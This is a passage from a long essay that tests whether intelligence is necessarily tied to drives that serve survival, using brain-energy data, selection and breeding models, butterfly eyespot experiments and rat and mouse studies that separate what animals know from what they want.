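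In vertebrates other than humans, the brain uses between 2 and 10 per cent of the body's energy, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. For someone who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest, that is 300 kilocalories, or about three bananas. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives figures for the brain's share of the energy that a body uses at rest:

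| Animal | Brain's share of resting energy use |
|---|---|
| Most mammals | 3–4% |
| Monkeys and apes | about 8% |
| Adult humans | 20–25% |
| Five-year-old children | 44% |
| Newborn humans | about 87% |

The brain also needs a steady supply of energy when food is scarce. Many other organs can manage on less for a while, but the brain can't, as *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* points out. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* adds that interrupting the brain's energy supply generally does lasting damage to its development and to cognitive performance. A large brain is therefore a risk in a famine, even if it is useful at other times.

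A brain's energy use also rises steeply with its size. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that, across mammals, a brain with 100 times the volume uses about 50 times the energy, whereas a body with 100 times the volume uses only about 31 times as much. These figures compare species, and the pattern may not hold within one. *The effects of laboratory housing and spatial enrichment on brain size* found no relation between brain size and resting energy use among wild-caught eastern mosquitofish, after adjusting for body size. Their brains may be too small to noticeably affect their total energy use.

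If energy limits brain size, large brains should evolve mainly in animals that can supply the energy they need. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, tested this with data on body temperature, newborn size and brain size for more than a thousand species. A large newborn has received a lot of food from its parents before birth or hatching, which helps its brain grow early. In a warm body, the brain takes relatively less energy to run. Brain size, adjusted for body size, increased with both newborn size and body temperature, and the two together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The usefulness of a large brain predicts the pattern less well on its own. Song and colleagues note that birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have larger brains for their size than fish with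 more complex diets or social lives.

These are correlations, and brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. Still, they fit the idea that a lineage keeps a large brain only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. An animal gets those benefits by using its brain in ways that help it survive or breed. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, male guppies with larger brains were better at learning their way to a female. Such learning can offset the drawbacks of extra brain tissue by increasing the number of offspring, but a male that learned mazes purely out of interest in them would have the same drawbacks without the added offspring.

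### A model with four types

A small model shows how quickly selection could produce the coupling. The population contains animals of high and low intelligence, and some of each have "serving" ends, which raise fitness, while others have "idle" ends, which don't. Offspring have the same intelligence and ends as their parents. The fitness values in the table are invented. A fitness of 1.2 means that each animal leaves an average of 1.2 offspring. A type's share after *n* generations is its fitness raised to the power *n*, divided by the sum of these powers for all four types.

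| Type | Fitness | Share at start | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence, serving ends | 1.0 | 25% | 25.7% | 13.7% | 2.5% |
| Low intelligence, idle ends | 0.8 | 25% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| High intelligence, serving ends | 1.2 | 25% | 63.9% | 84.8% | 97.4% |
| High intelligence, idle ends | 0.6 | 25% | 2.0% | 0.08% | 0.00009% |

After 20 generations, intelligent animals with serving ends make up about 97 per cent of the population. Only about one in a million of the highly intelligent animals has idle ends, because these animals leave half as many offspring in each generation as those with serving ends, and 0.5<sup>20</sup> is about one in a million. Someone who studied the survivors could easily conclude that intelligence and serving ends were inseparable, even though the population began with equal numbers of every type.

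Intelligence gives no advantage by itself in this model. At the start, the two intelligent types have an average fitness of 0.9, and so do the two less intelligent types. A larger brain lowers an animal's fitness by 0.2, which is the difference between the two idle types. If the animal has serving ends, the brain also adds 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2. Intelligence becomes common only because it spreads along with the ends that make it advantageous.

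A milder penalty for idle ends would produce the same result more slowly. If intelligent animals with idle ends had a fitness of 1.1 instead of 0.6, they would fall to about one in a million of the highly intelligent in about 160 generations. For a bird that breeds at two years old, that is a little over three centuries.

The model treats ends as all or nothing, but real animals have several at once. A person can collect stamps and also eat, marry and raise children, and the collecting may reduce their fitness very little. So the argument predicts that minds with only idle ends should be very rare, but it allows for animals that have some useless ends, such as scrub-jays that hide stones.

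Even a very intelligent animal would probably do badly if its goals had nothing to do with survival or reproduction. An animal that wanted only to count sand could work out that it had to eat to keep counting, but it would have to survive long enough to do so, and a newborn mammal needs to want milk well before it can reason about what milk is for. An adult that ate only to keep counting would still have little reason to spend months raising young, unless it expected them to help it count.

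Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account of why animals have drives even for things that a cleverer mind might treat purely as means. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they point out that information often turns out to be useful in ways an animal couldn't have foreseen. An animal that enjoys investigating a strange patch of ground will sometimes find something valuable there without having estimated the chances. Another mind could notice that such investigations had been useful in the past and decide to check odd patches of ground whenever it took little effort, without enjoying it. Their example of a system that works without such feelings is the chess program Stockfish, though chess is a much more limited environment than a meadow.

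### Whether the missing type can arise

The best objection to the selection argument is that its model assumes the point in dispute. The model starts with all four types, including intelligent animals with only idle ends, which the constraint reading says could not exist. If that type is left out and the other three start in equal numbers, intelligent animals with serving ends again make up 97.4 per cent of the population after 20 generations, a difference of less than one part in a million from the original result. The survivors therefore look the same whether selection removed the missing type or it had never existed.

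The comparison with churches fails here. Records of collapsed churches show that medieval masons could build bad ones, but no one has a record of an intelligent animal that starved because it was interested only in something useless to its survival, such as pebbles.

The assumption is open to some doubt because traits in real animals don't always vary independently. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that the two were genetically linked in fish bred for brain size, so selection for one would tend to change the other. Such a link could make some combinations of traits rare or hard to breed, but it is far from showing that they are impossible. Bostrom himself allows that an agent may not really have a set of motivations unless they are integrated with how it makes decisions.

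Anyone who wants to defend the assumption needs an argument that doesn't rely on selection, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer one. They describe someone desperate to feed a family who can earn enough only by making tiny titanium cubes. This person would learn to make them very efficiently and wouldn't quit out of boredom. They argue that for every mind that can work out how to make cubes for the sake of something else, another mind could have the same calculations connected directly to its actions, and would make cubes just as skilfully for their own sake.

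This is a strong argument against the idea that knowing how to make cubes involves caring about food or family, but it is less effective against someone like Jaeger. The cube-maker is a living person with a full set of drives, and Jaeger would say that those drives enable the person to notice which features of a workshop matter. The argument depends on the calculations still working in a mind without the drives. The previous section found no good reason to doubt that they would, but the example doesn't establish it.

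A third possibility is that evolution had no path to intelligent animals with only idle ends, so selection never had any to remove. No animal moves around on wheels, although wheels work very well, probably because no series of small, useful changes leads from a leg to a wheel. Intelligence may be similar. Animal brains evolved out of older systems for feeding and escaping, and perhaps no mutation could detach the intelligence from those systems and leave it working. The particular-ends claim could still be false in that case, just as engineers can build wheels because they don't have to start with a leg.

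If intelligent animals with idle ends can arise by mutation, a population could contain a few of them even while selection removes them. Suppose that one in every thousand offspring of intelligent animals with serving ends was born with idle ends instead. With the fitness values in the table, selection would keep removing these animals and mutation would keep replacing them, until they made up about two in a thousand highly intelligent animals. If such animals can't arise, there would be none. In a real population, the difference would be easiest to see among the young, before selection has had much time to act.

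## How to tell a constraint from an effect of selection

Finding more examples of intelligent animals with ordinary drives does little to settle why intelligence and drives go together, because we would expect such animals whether the link is a constraint or an effect of selection. Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it was more probable under that explanation. We can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to calculate how little these examples favor either explanation.

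Suppose someone considers the constraint and contingency readings equally likely, then examines ten intelligent lineages and finds that all have drives that served fitness. If the constraint reading is true, every lineage had to have such drives, so the probability of this result is 1. If the contingency reading is true, an exception might occasionally have survived selection, so let the probability be 0.999 for each lineage. For all ten it is 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.990. The probability of the constraint reading therefore rises from 50 per cent to 1 / (1 + 0.990), or 50.25 per cent. A hundred such lineages would raise it only to 52.5 per cent.

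A defender of the constraint reading could object that 0.999 is too high. If selection were so slack that half of all intelligent lineages would lack such drives, the chance of finding them in all ten would be about one in a thousand, and the probability of the constraint reading would rise to 99.9 per cent. The energy a brain uses is one reason to doubt that selection is that slack. But suppose that, if the contingency reading is true, strict selection (0.999) and slack selection (0.5) are equally likely. Ten lineages then raise the probability of the constraint reading to 67 per cent, and another ninety raise it only to 69, because the first ten have already made slack selection very unlikely.

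The lineages aren't independent tests, because they share the suspected cause. If natural selection reliably removes intelligent animals whose goals don't help them survive or reproduce, it does so in crows and elephants alike. Similarly, every man in ten restaurants that require ties will be wearing one, but this doesn't show that men can't eat without ties. Treating the lineages as independent, each with the average probability of about 0.75, would wrongly give 95 per cent confidence in a constraint after only ten.

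Many lineages also share ancestors. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values combine motives common to mammals with human cognition and several thousand years of culture. If they are right about the shared motives, elephants, dogs and people all inherited fear, so they are not three separate cases of an intelligent animal acquiring it. Comparing animals whose intelligence evolved separately reduces this problem, but natural selection also shaped those animals, so it could still explain why they have both intelligence and motives.

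A single well-attested exception would change the odds much more than a search that found none. Suppose careful investigators report a mind that plans well but lacks the ends that the constraint reading requires. If that reading is true, the report must be mistaken. Even careful investigators make mistakes, so we can assign the report a probability of 0.01. If the contingency reading is true, such minds can exist but may be hard to find, so we can assign the report a probability of 0.3. Starting from equal odds, the report would lower the probability of the constraint reading to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.3), or about 3 per cent. With the same figures, a search that found no exception would raise it from 50 to only 59 per cent.

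These probabilities are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values. The exception is 30 times as probable on one reading as on the other, while for the ten lineages the ratio is about 1.01. So it makes sense to look for exceptions, particularly where selection hasn't already removed them.

### Missing forms

Biologists have a similar problem explaining why many imaginable bodies don't exist. *Two Concepts of Constraint* (Amundson 1994) discusses a thought experiment by the biologist Pere Alberch, in which each point on a chart represents a body, placed according to two measurements. Real organisms form clusters with empty space between them. Natural selection may have eliminated the bodies that would have filled the gaps, or it may be that no embryo can develop into one.

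To find out, Alberch would take the animals in one cluster and let them breed at random for many generations, with as little competition as possible, using chemicals or radiation to raise the mutation rate. He would also record embryos that died of malformations, since selection can act before birth. If selection had caused the gaps between clusters, the descendants should spread across the chart. If development had caused them, most descendants should fall into the old clusters, with a few small new clusters of forms that couldn't survive in the wild. Alberch expected something closer to the second result.

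The same chart could have intelligence on one axis and the usefulness of an animal's ends on the other. The corner for highly intelligent animals with only useless ends would be empty, but the reason would depend on whether a constraint or selection had emptied it.

A limit of the kind Alberch had in mind is usually called a "developmental constraint". In 1985, John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues, including Alberch, defined this, in the wording Amundson quotes, as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability" that results from how the developmental system is built and works. A phenotype is the set of traits an organism has, as opposed to its genes. The definition covers biases that make some forms rare and limitations that can rule them out.

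A developmental constraint is still much weaker than the constraint reading requires, because it limits only what a particular kind of embryo can become. McGhee, in *Constraint Boundaries in the Evolution of Form*, distinguishes limits set by geometry and function, which stay fixed over geological time, from limits set by development and ancestry, which can move. The particular-ends claim is supposed to hold for every mind, so it has to describe a fixed limit.

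### The breeder's equation

When two traits usually occur together, breeders can try to separate them by choosing parents that combine them in an unusual way. The breeder's equation predicts how far the traits will move:

response = Gβ

Here β lists the strength of selection on each trait, meaning how steeply fitness rises as the trait increases. G is a table of heritable variation, with each trait's genetic variance and each pair of traits' genetic covariance. The variance measures how much individuals differ in a trait for genetic reasons, and the covariance measures how much the same genetic differences affect both traits. The response is the change in each trait's average after one generation.

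Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.95. A breeder selects for more of trait A and less of trait B, with a strength of 1 for A and −1 for B. Each trait responds to the selection on it directly and also, through the covariance, to the selection on the other:

- response of A = (1 × 1) + (0.95 × −1) = 0.05
- response of B = (0.95 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −0.05

If the covariance had been zero, the responses would have been 1 and −1. If the breeder had selected for more of both traits, each would have risen by 1.95, which is 39 times as much as A rose under opposite selection. As long as G stayed the same, 20 generations of opposite selection would separate A and B as much as one generation does when the covariance is zero, though after the first few generations the traits might look inseparable. The response to opposite selection is zero only if the covariance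 is exactly 1.

The equation also allows two reasons for a population not to change. G may contain no variation in the relevant direction, or selection may not favour a change. If the constraint reading is right, no population has any heritable variation towards intelligent animals with only idle ends. If the contingency reading is right, such variation may exist, but selection works against it. These are hard to tell apart in the wild because the population stays the same either way. A breeder controls β by choosing the parents, so if the population then changes in the chosen direction, a lack of variation can't have been what kept it the same before.

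### Butterflies with mismatched eyespots

Allen, Beldade and colleagues tried to separate linked traits in the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* (*Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, 2008). The butterfly's wings have several eyespots, each with a white centre surrounded by a black ring and a gold ring. They studied the size of the eyespots and their colour, meaning the proportions of black and gold. A butterfly with one large eyespot tends to have other large ones, and the same is true of unusually black eyespots.

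For the pairs of eyespots they chose, the genetic correlation (the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour. With these figures in place of 0.95 in the example above, opposite selection moves each eyespot by 0.42 for size and 0.32 for colour. On these figures alone, mismatched colours should have been only a little harder to breed than mismatched sizes.

For each trait, Allen and colleagues bred some lines for the same change in both eyespots and others for opposite changes, such as a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear one. They bred two lines for each combination and kept unselected lines for comparison. In each generation they measured up to about 240 females per line, picked the 35 or 40 most extreme, and mated them with randomly chosen males.

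After ten generations of selecting the eyespots in the same direction, their average size had moved 4 to 6 standard deviations away from the unselected lines, and their average colour 2 to 3. Selecting them in opposite directions quickly produced butterflies with combinations of large and small eyespots that the starting population hadn't contained, but it produced no new combinations of black and gold. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of response, measured as the change in an eyespot per unit of selection.

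| Trait | Both eyespots selected in the same direction | Eyespots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29–0.37 | 0.20–0.44 |
| Colour | 0.10–0.19 | 0.002–0.04 |

Sizes changed in opposite directions about as easily as they changed together, but colours hardly changed in opposite directions at all. Three of the eight rates for opposite colours did not differ significantly from zero.

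Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how eyespots develop. The centre of each eyespot sends out a chemical signal, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. The centres work fairly independently, so genes can change one without changing the others. Colour depends on how the surrounding tissue reacts to the signal. If the tissue reacts the same way across the whole wing, no gene can make one eyespot blacker and another more golden.

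To test this, they pierced the wings of pupae where no eyespot normally grows, which causes one to form. The new eyespots were blacker in lines bred for black eyespots than in lines bred for gold ones. Selection had therefore also changed the wing tissue outside the normal eyespots.

The comparison is imperfect because the size experiment used forewing eyespots and the colour experiment used hindwing eyespots. But breeding for mismatched sizes on the forewing also produced mismatched sizes in the same two hindwing eyespots that couldn't be bred to have mismatched colours. Allen and colleagues also accept that their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Natural selection may have acted differently on colour and size in the past, or the starting population may have contained rare genes for mismatched sizes and, by chance, none for mismatched colours.

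Before the butterflies were bred, both traits showed similar correlations, so nobody could have predicted from these which pair would separate. Nor can we predict from the strength of the coupling in animals what would happen if someone tried to breed intelligence and drives apart. A successful attempt would be more informative than a failed one, because a failure, like the one with the eyespot colours, would show only what one population could do with the genes it had in the time available.

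### Forbidden phenotypes

The fossil record covers hundreds of millions of years, far longer than ten generations of butterflies. Vermeij (2015), in *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, lists 32 forms or ways of life that seem workable but have evolved rarely or never. Most are missing from particular groups or habitats. For instance, no bird has venom or bears live young. Flight alone can't explain the lack of live birth, because bats fly and bear live young. Vermeij rejects the explanation that birds lay eggs because their ancestors did, since live birth has evolved in many other groups whose ancestors laid eggs.

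Only one item on the list, travel on wheels, is missing from all organisms. Vermeij suggests that this is because flat, open ground is scarce in nature and because a part that turns freely on an axle is hard to grow. If flat ground is scarce, wheels would be useless to most animals, so selection wouldn't favour them. The difficulty of growing such a part, however, is a developmental constraint. The absence of wheels doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

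Vermeij believes that no constraint on phenotypes is absolute and that natural selection ultimately both imposes and lifts the constraints that others attribute to development. He thinks most of them are ultimately limits on an individual's time and energy. His best evidence is a list of at least 35 kinds of phenotype that did not exist in the late Ordovician, about 450 million years ago, but evolved later, including leaves, flight and land vertebrates. A naturalist living then might have thought all of them impossible.

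This is a good reason not to infer from a form's absence that it is impossible. But it doesn't show that most missing forms are possible, because Vermeij drew up the second list from forms that later appeared, so that list couldn't include an impossible one. The limit on the eyespots may also have lasted, since Allen and colleagues report that related species have eyespots of mismatched sizes but not mismatched colours on the same wing surface.

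A more systematic method is to map the possible forms first and then see which ones exist. The palaeontologist David Raup introduced such maps in the 1960s. One can describe a coiled shell with a few numbers, such as how quickly the tube widens with each turn. Varying these numbers generates every shell they can describe, including many that no animal has ever grown. *Limits in the evolution of biological form* (McGhee, 2015) applies the method to ammonoids, which were coiled-shelled relatives of squid, and to brachiopods and spiral colonies of bryozoans. McGhee attributes the limits he finds to both function and development. He also considers forms that life on Earth couldn't develop but that might exist elsewhere.

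Minds are harder to map than shells. The geometry of a coil guarantees that a shell in an empty region could at least exist as a shape, but no comparable formula generates every possible mind. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* points out that people can only imagine unfamiliar organisms by starting from the world they know, which may bias them towards certain possibilities. The same could be true of imagining minds. The sand-counter, for instance, is easy to picture partly because it resembles a dedicated human surveyor.

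### Whether development and selection are rivals

Salazar-Ciudad (2021) argues in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* that it is misleading to ask whether development or selection is responsible for a missing form. Bodies form only because cells in an embryo move and interact, so development makes variation possible. Calling development a constraint assumes that bodies would otherwise vary equally in every direction, but Salazar-Ciudad argues that no process of development could produce such variation. In each generation, development supplies a range of bodies, and selection determines which of them leave offspring. If selection favours limbs that are both very long and very thin but embryos can't grow them, the animals may evolve limbs that are long and less thin, and both processes will have shaped that result.

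The disagreement is partly about emphasis. *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis* (Futuyma, 2017) defends the mainstream view that selection produces adaptation by sorting genetic variation, but also accepts that biochemistry and development affect which variations arise.

Salazar-Ciudad's objection is convincing about limbs, but the two readings of animal minds differ on whether a mind can be intelligent without drives such as hunger. Suppose that development never produced an intelligent jay without hunger, and that selection would have removed one if it had. Both processes would help explain why no such jays exist. The constraint reading would still be false if an intelligent machine could lack those drives.

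Salazar-Ciudad also points out that the number of forms nobody has observed is infinite, so an absence needs explaining only if there was some reason to expect the form. This is more of a problem for the contingency reading, which needs a reason to expect intelligent animals with only idle ends. Animals do have some idle ends, as the stone-hiding jays show, and they differ in intelligence. But butterfly eyespots also differ in colour, and breeders still couldn't get a black one and a gold one on the same wing. Variation in each trait is a reason to look for the combination, but not enough to assume that it exists.

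Selection and development can also be hard to tell apart inside an embryo. *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals* (2018) attributes some very old limits on animal bodies, such as the inability of specialised cells to divide, to the complex interactions between the parts of a developing embryo. A mutation that changes one part may disturb others badly enough to kill the embryo. If a mutation that separated planning from hunger also fatally damaged the heart, a breeder would never see the resulting animal, even if its mind would have worked. Alberch's record of dead embryos would therefore matter as much for minds as for bodies.

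### Observations that would separate the readings

A useful test has to replace or redirect an animal's ends rather than remove them all, because an animal without motives would probably do nothing, which both readings allow for. It also matters which ends the test alters. If an animal lost its liking for salt and still planned well, a defender of the constraint reading could reply that its other drives were enough to keep its mind working. That result would be harder to explain away if the altered end was close to self-maintenance, such as fear of being killed.

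Selective breeding can test whether intelligence and drives share so much of their genetic basis that they change together. If breeders could raise intelligence while steadily weakening a drive, or change a drive without affecting intelligence, the link would look more like the one between eyespot sizes, even if they never produced an animal with no useful drives.

Ends that reduce fitness are harder to interpret because they could support either reading. *Morphological ant mimics*, a study of animals that resemble ants imperfectly, detects constraints by looking for traits that fall short of what selection would favour. By the same logic, a harmful drive that persisted in every intelligent lineage might suggest that cognition requires it. The contingency reading would be better supported by an animal that acquires a new end, uses its normal skills to pursue it, and dies or fails to breed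 as a result. A moth circling a lamp is a poor example because it may just be steering badly rather than pursuing a new end.

Only minds that natural selection didn't make avoid the shared cause altogether. But a machine trained on human writing might pick up human ends from it, so finding those ends in the machine wouldn't show that intelligence requires them. A machine might also protect itself only as a means to some other goal, as the sand-counter would.

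| Observation | If the constraint reading is right | If the contingency reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| An experimenter or an injury alters an animal's ends | Prediction and planning should deteriorate when the ends that cognition requires are lost | The animal should be able to use the knowledge it already had for different ends |
| Breeders select for high intelligence and weaker or altered drives | The two should resist separation in every species, as the eyespot colours did in one | They should come apart in at least some species, as the eyespot sizes did |
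| An animal pursues an end that shortens its life or stops it breeding | Its cognition should fail as the end displaces self-maintenance | It should be able to pursue the end with its normal skill, although selection will usually remove such animals |
| A process other than natural selection produces an intelligent system | The system should value self-maintenance, or whichever ends cognition requires, for its own sake | Its final goals should depend on how it was made, and it may value its own survival only as a means or not at all |

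## Experiments that separate what an animal knows from what it wants

If an animal's knowledge and motives were inseparable, changing what it wants should damage what it knows. For about a century, psychologists have run experiments that come close to testing this, mostly on rats and mostly to answer other questions. They teach an animal something, change how much it wants the thing it learned about, and observe how it uses what it learned.

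### A maze without food

Many psychologists in the 1920s thought that animals learn through reward. On this view, a rat that finds food after turning left becomes more likely to turn left, and a rat that never finds food in a maze should learn very little about it. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested this in 1930 with a maze of 14 junctions, each with one way on and one dead end. They ran hungry rats through it once a day and counted the wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

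The rats that always found food at the end of the maze made steadily fewer mistakes, while the rats that never found food there improved only a little. The third group resembled the unfed rats until day 11. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, it did as well as the rats fed there every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data. The rats can't have learned 14 turns from one meal, so they must have learned most of the layout earlier, when knowing it brought them no food.

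This is known as latent learning. The experiments don't settle whether learning needs reward, because a rat leaves the maze when it reaches the end and may find leaving rewarding. The unfed rats improved slightly, which suggests they had some reason to reach the end. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that some still treated these experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reward.

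Jensen also disputes the textbook claim that only a mental map, Tolman's own explanation, can account for the result. Tolman's best-known evidence that rats use such maps to find shortcuts has not replicated well. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies comprising 46 attempts to repeat the shortcut experiment, reports that only a few found the original effect. But that experiment was separate from the one with 14 junctions, where rats could have learned the turns without a map.

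A bigger limitation here is that the third group was hungry throughout. Its drive didn't change on day 11, but the route now led to food. The experiment shows that a rat can gather knowledge before it has a use for it. A different experiment, one that changes the rat's goal, is needed to show what then happens to that knowledge.

### Food that has made a rat ill

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated what rats knew from what they wanted by putting them off a food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the free food, by letting the rats eat the food and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever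 again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed less than the control rats. Adams and Dickinson got this result twice, once when the rats had received the two foods on separate days and once when the foods had alternated within each session.

Because the lever gave no food during the test, the rats could not discover then that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two facts they had learned at different times: that this lever gave this food, and that this food was bad. If reward had only strengthened a habit of pressing, without the rats learning what the lever produced, the two groups should have pressed equally. The control group rules out the possibility that any food aversion makes rats press less, and later tests confirmed that the aversions in the two groups were about equally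 strong.

Rats don't always use their knowledge this way. Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more practice at the lever kept pressing it after the food had become unpleasant. Their pressing had turned into a habit that no longer depended on wanting the food.

Even without so much practice, an aversion can take time to affect what a rat does. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after a single session with the sugar. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the taste. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had fallen ill right after the sugar performed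 the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

In another experiment, every rat fell ill straight after the sugar. Half then tasted it again, and the rest had water. Tasting the sugar again made the rats perform the first of the two steps towards it less, but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the reward respond directly to the change in its value, whereas earlier actions change only once the rat has experienced the new value. A rat can therefore have an aversion to sugar and still take the first step towards getting some, because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes sugar.

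This makes the separation between knowledge and motive more complicated than the 1981 result suggests, but also more complete. The rat's knowledge of how to get sugar, its bodily reaction to the taste, and the value it places on sugar when it starts a sequence of actions can all change at different times.

### A salty cue that became attractive

An aversion makes a rat stop wanting something. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, did the opposite and made rats want something they had always found disgusting.

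Researchers put tubes in rats' mouths to deliver a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, because rats usually refuse to drink anything so salty. Just before each dose, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A different lever and sound came before each dose of sugar solution, and neither solution followed a third lever. The rats received the doses without having to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

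After at least 50 pairings of each kind, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so these rats had never been short of it. The next day, the levers appeared again but no solution followed. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that had predicted nothing.

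Some theories of learning can't easily explain this. They hold that an animal stores a single value for each cue and adjusts it a little after each experience:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (latest experience − old value)

The learning rate of 0.1 is invented. If a disgusting taste counts as −1, the lever's value after 50 doses is about −0.99. If the salt then becomes pleasant, at +1, the rat has to taste it seven more times before the lever's value rises above zero. The actual rats needed no further tastes. They behaved as though they had stored the fact that the lever predicted salt and worked out how attractive the salt was from what their bodies needed at the time.

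Later the same day, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats the salt after each appearance of the lever. The rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they enjoy a taste, 40 times as much as on any earlier day. But tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive. That night, the rats voluntarily drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they hadn't tasted the stronger solution since the day of the shortage.

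Robinson and Berridge mention that the rats' experience with the sugar lever may have made them readier to treat a metal lever as attractive. That could explain why they nibbled the salt lever, but not why they chose it over the lever that predicted nothing.

This is the clearest case of an animal using old knowledge for a new end, which the contingency reading predicts animals can do. But the knowledge was simple. Nibbling the lever couldn't bring salt, so the rats were reacting to a sign of salt, not planning how to get it. This may be why they didn't need to taste the salt first, whereas Balleine and colleagues' rats needed to taste the sugar.

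### Mice without dopamine

Another way to separate knowledge from motive is to weaken the motive and see whether the animal can still learn. Researchers can do this by depleting dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another and that is involved in the pursuit of rewards. They have disagreed about whether dopamine also makes rewards pleasant or enables animals to learn about them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence, added new tests of dopamine-depleted animals, and concluded that it does neither. They suggested that dopamine makes an animal want a reward, so an animal without it could still enjoy food and learn about it but wouldn't be drawn to it.

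Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington produced a more complete loss of dopamine by breeding mice whose brain cells cannot make it. Without treatment, the mice move very little, stop eating, and starve within weeks of birth. Daily injections of L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, keep them alive. Each injection wears off within a day, so researchers can test the same mouse with and without dopamine.

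In work published in 2005, the laboratory trained these mice to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. Mice without dopamine barely moved, so the researchers gave some of them caffeine to make them active enough to go through the maze. When these mice later received L-dopa, the way they went for the food showed that they had already learned where it was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

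Caffeine weakens that conclusion somewhat, because it acts on some of the same brain circuits as dopamine and may have replaced part of dopamine's effect on learning. The laboratory also found in 2009 that mice without dopamine failed to learn to fear a cue that came before a shock. Some learning therefore depends on dopamine, so removing it impairs more than motivation.

The mice are still useful evidence because they lacked such a basic motive. Without treatment, they starve with food beside them. If learning about food required an active drive to get it, the mice on caffeine should have learned nothing in the maze. They also show why animals without this motive would be hard to find in nature, since these mice survive only with daily injections.

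### Why knowledge might come apart from motive

Simple nervous systems often don't separate knowledge from motive. A cockroach runs when a gust of air hits its sensory hairs. The same signal indicates that something is approaching and makes the legs move, and no part of the cockroach registers the approach without also triggering the run. Millikan calls such a state a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle books with a head at each end. The honeybee's dance is another example, because it both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

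A pushmi-pullyu representation is quick and needs little brain tissue, but the animal can use its information for only one thing. Suppose a rat knows ten places and has four needs: food, water, salt and shelter. It would need 40 instructions to cover every combination of place and need, but only ten facts and four levels of urgency if it stored what is at each place and tracked each need separately. If a flood washed out one place, the rat would have to revise one fact instead of four instructions. An animal that stored facts and needs separately could also do what Robinson and Berridge's rats did with the salt lever.

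The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives a fuller account of how this separation could have evolved in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) summarises and then criticises his account. Sterelny starts with what he calls detection systems, which each connect one cue to one response, as in the cockroach. These work well where the cue is reliable, but other animals can exploit them. Some predators imitate the flashes fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that come.

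One remedy is to check several cues before responding. Reed warblers have to tell their own eggs from those of cuckoos, and they use an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. Another remedy is to have more than one response available. An animal that has noticed a predator might run, move closer, or keep feeding while watching it. An animal that can both check several cues and respond in several ways has states that track the world without being tied to any particular action. Sterelny calls these decoupled representations, and in humans he thinks they are close enough to what we ordinarily call beliefs.

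Sterelny doesn't think the same argument explains desires. Predators and parasites gain by deceiving an animal, but the parts of its own body gain almost nothing from sending one another false signals, since they all depend on the same animal's reproduction. Natural selection should therefore make the body's signals of its needs clearer over time. An animal can respond to thirst without forming preferences about drinks, and if it is also cold, a built-in ranking can determine which need comes first. Sterelny thinks that humans and perhaps a few other species also represent goals and plan how to reach them, but that the shift to doing so is probably incomplete even in humans.

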